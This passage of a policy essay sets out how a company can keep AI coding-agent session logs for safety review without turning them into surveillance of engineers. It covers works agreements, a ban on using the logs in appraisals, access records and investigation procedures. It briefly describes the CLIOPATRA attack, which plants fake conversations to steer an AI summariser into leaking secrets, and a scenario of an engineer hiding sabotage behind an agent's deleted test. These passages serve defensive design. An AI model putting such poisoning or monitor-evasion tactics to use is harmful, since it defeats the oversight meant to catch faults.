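The test at Imperial College is only mildly reassuring for an employer, because it assumed that the attacker was an outsider with public information. Brandt's manager also knows who was on holiday, who owns which code and who complained about the agent last week.

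An attacker may also be able to plant conversations. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, did this on their own copy of Clio. Their fake conversations were grouped with the target's, making the group large enough to report, and steered its summary towards the target's secret. They recovered the medical history from up to 65% of artificial medical chats. Anthropic considers such an attack extremely difficult in practice, partly because outsiders don't know in advance when it will take a sample. A company's own employees, however, might know when it will. Annamalai and colleagues conclude that layers of informal protection aren't enough and that such systems need formal guarantees, of which differential privacy is the best known.

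### Works agreements and the ban on use in appraisals

The technical steps work only as long as nobody with authority reverses them. In Germany, where a works council can block monitoring technology, the company and the council can put the whole design into a works agreement, a contract that binds both. According to Bitkom, the agreement must clearly define the purpose of the data processing. The two sides should also establish which kinds of monitoring the software makes possible and which the company may use. If they can't agree on everything at once, Bitkom suggests an interim agreement that lets the company introduce the tool and gives the works council the right to audit it.

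Employers and unions are closer on this than one might expect. The union IG Metall holds that employers must not use AI to monitor employees' performance and behaviour. On the employers' side, Brenscheidt (2026) advises companies in *Negotiating AI Works Agreements in Germany* to settle explicitly the purpose, retention period, access rights and forbidden uses of performance data. He writes that such data are often the works council's deepest concern, but that the two sides can usually agree on terms that don't hamper legitimate work.

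Brenscheidt recommends that only material changes to a tool reopen the agreement, so that companies don't have to renegotiate every new version. Minor changes would require only notice and a period for review. For Brandt's company, a faster version of the agent could be a minor change. Adding a field that contains engineers' names, or letting a new group of people read the logs, would be material.

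Ruhr-Universität Bochum's *Kommentierte Muster-Betriebsvereinbarung KI*, a model works agreement with commentary, describes a standing board at Deutsche Telekom with equal numbers of management and employee representatives. The board meets every four weeks and can approve or reject each AI system after assessing the risk it poses to staff. Low-risk systems usually come under the existing agreement without new talks. The commentary also cites surveys in which the share of German companies with rules specifically for AI rose from 2% in 2024 to 13% in 2025, so most works councils have little experience of writing such rules.

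A company without a works council can adopt the same terms as a policy and let staff elect representatives to oversee it. This is weaker because management can usually withdraw a policy, but staff and outsiders would at least notice if that happened.

Whatever its form, the agreement should forbid managers to use agent logs in appraisals. The ban should cover uses like the one described in CNIL (2024), counting hours worked from security logs, which is a misuse of the logs' purpose and punishable under French law. It should also cover scores and summaries made from the logs, or a manager could avoid the ban by asking for those instead. Managers should identify the evidence behind each appraisal so that Brandt can see whether any of it came from an agent session.

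Hou and colleagues include a ban on ranking individuals among five defaults for tools that log coding agents. The other four are:

- collection only from developers who opt in, with the right to withdraw
- a minimum group size for reports
- coaching shown only to the developer, and only combined figures for management
- limits on how long the company keeps raw transcripts

These defaults suit a coaching tool, but safety monitoring would not work if it were opt-in. An engineer who was sabotaging a model would not opt in. Many honest engineers would not either, so the company would also miss agents' faults in their sessions. Staff should instead have a collective say in the rules for safety logs.

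A ban also has a legal limit in Germany, where the Federal Labour Court held in 2023 that a works agreement can't prevent an employer from presenting evidence in court. If the company dismissed Brandt and Brandt sued, a judge might still consider a log that the agreement barred the company from using. Deletion gives stronger protection because the company can't present a log it no longer has.

### A record of who reads the logs

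The company should record every time someone opens a session or looks up a code. CNIL's recommendation on security logs applies because a reviewer who opens Brandt's session is reading personal data. CNIL advises recording who performed each operation, when, what they did and which data it concerned. The company should store these records separately from the main system, preferably where software can add entries but not overwrite old ones. People with access should sign acceptable-use rules, and an alert should go off if anyone with an authorised account changes an entry.

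This record needs real names because its purpose is to check the reviewers. Some of them may be engineers, in which case the company is openly monitoring developers, for a reason it can explain to them. The monitoring covers only what they do with other people's data.

Someone also has to read this record. In the example, reviewers should open about 120 sessions a week, 60 flagged and 60 from the random sample. If the record shows 400, someone has probably been browsing. The staff's representatives can check these totals every month without seeing any session. They should also check the gatekeeper, who could otherwise look up anyone unnoticed.

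### A separate route for investigating people

The company will sometimes have to investigate an engineer. If the only rule is that nobody may use the logs for this, managers will break it in the first serious case, and then it will mean little in the next. The company should have a separate procedure that requires:

- a specific suspicion, in writing, against a particular person or account
- approval by two people outside that person's management, one of them chosen by staff
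- a limit on which sessions and dates the investigators may read
- investigators who don't also review agents
- notice to the person once it can no longer harm the investigation

If the suspect is the chief executive, the approval should come from the board. The procedure should also forbid searches for the source of a lawful whistleblower's report.

If a safety reviewer checking an agent finds what looks like theft, the reviewer should stop reading and send the code to the gatekeeper. The gatekeeper compares the session with a written list of serious matters and starts the procedure if the session fits. Without the list, any careless instruction could become a reason for an investigation. But if reviewers had to ignore theft, the company would be foolish to let them handle the logs.

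### Small teams, emergencies and malicious engineers

Engineers in small teams can't be anonymous, even with codes. The company should publish no figures for such teams and should assume that reviewers can identify their members. Brandt's protection then comes from the other parts of the design: the reviewer works elsewhere, the manager can't open the log, and nobody may use it in an appraisal.

In a company with only a dozen engineers, nobody may be distant enough from the others to review their sessions. The company could hire an outside firm to review coded sessions instead. For web filters, CNIL recommends pseudonymising data before they go to an outside supplier and, as far as possible, letting only the employer identify users. In a company this small, the engineers should choose who holds the secret needed to identify them from the codes.

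If an agent is copying a valuable model, security staff can stop it without waiting for the gatekeeper to tell them who D-4827 is, because the software can suspend every session under that code at once. If they still need the name urgently, an officer on duty should be able to look it up alone. The system would immediately notify the gatekeeper and a staff representative, and the officer would have to give written reasons within a day. The company should report how often this happens. One emergency look-up a year is plausible, but three a week would mean that the gatekeeper is not an effective check.

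The most difficult objection is that a malicious engineer could use the agent to hide sabotage. Suppose Brandt wants to remove a test that would expose a hidden flaw, and words the instruction so that the agent is likely to delete it. A reviewer looking for faults in the agent may blame it instead of Brandt. Codes help a little, because several suspicious deletions under the code D-4827 would stand out.

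The company could have software count the flags for each code and alert the gatekeeper when a code has too many. The example has 240 flags in four weeks, or 0.8 per engineer. If they fell at random, about 14 of the 300 engineers would have three or more, so three would be a poor reason to suspect anyone. Only about one engineer every ten weeks would have five or more by chance. But engineers who use agents heavily would reach five more often, so the gatekeeper should first compare the number of flags with the number of sessions.

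Such a count is developer monitoring, even though only software does the counting, and the company should say so in its written purpose. The count also wouldn't catch a patient saboteur who acts once every few months and gets a new code each time. A log with names would be somewhat more likely to catch one, although a single deleted test looks much the same whether or not the log names the engineer. The better defences are to have a second engineer approve important changes and to record by name everyone who gains access to a model's weights. Neither requires managers to read engineers' conversations with an agent.

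### Questions for an outside auditor

An auditor could answer these questions from documents, access records and a few tests. The answer to each should be yes.

1. Does a change to the logs' written purpose require the agreement of the staff's representatives?
2. When the auditor signs in with a line manager's account, does the system refuse to open any session?
3. Do reviewers see codes instead of names, and weeks instead of exact times?
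4. Does the gatekeeper work outside both human resources and the engineers' management?
5. Does every look-up of an identity in the past year have a written reason?
6. Does the number of sessions that reviewers opened match the number flagged and sampled?
7. Do any two overlapping groups in the company's reports differ by at least five people?
8. Have sessions past their deletion date disappeared from the backups as well?
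9. Is a random sample of appraisals and dismissals free of material from agent logs?
10. Did every investigation of an individual have its own approval and its own investigators?
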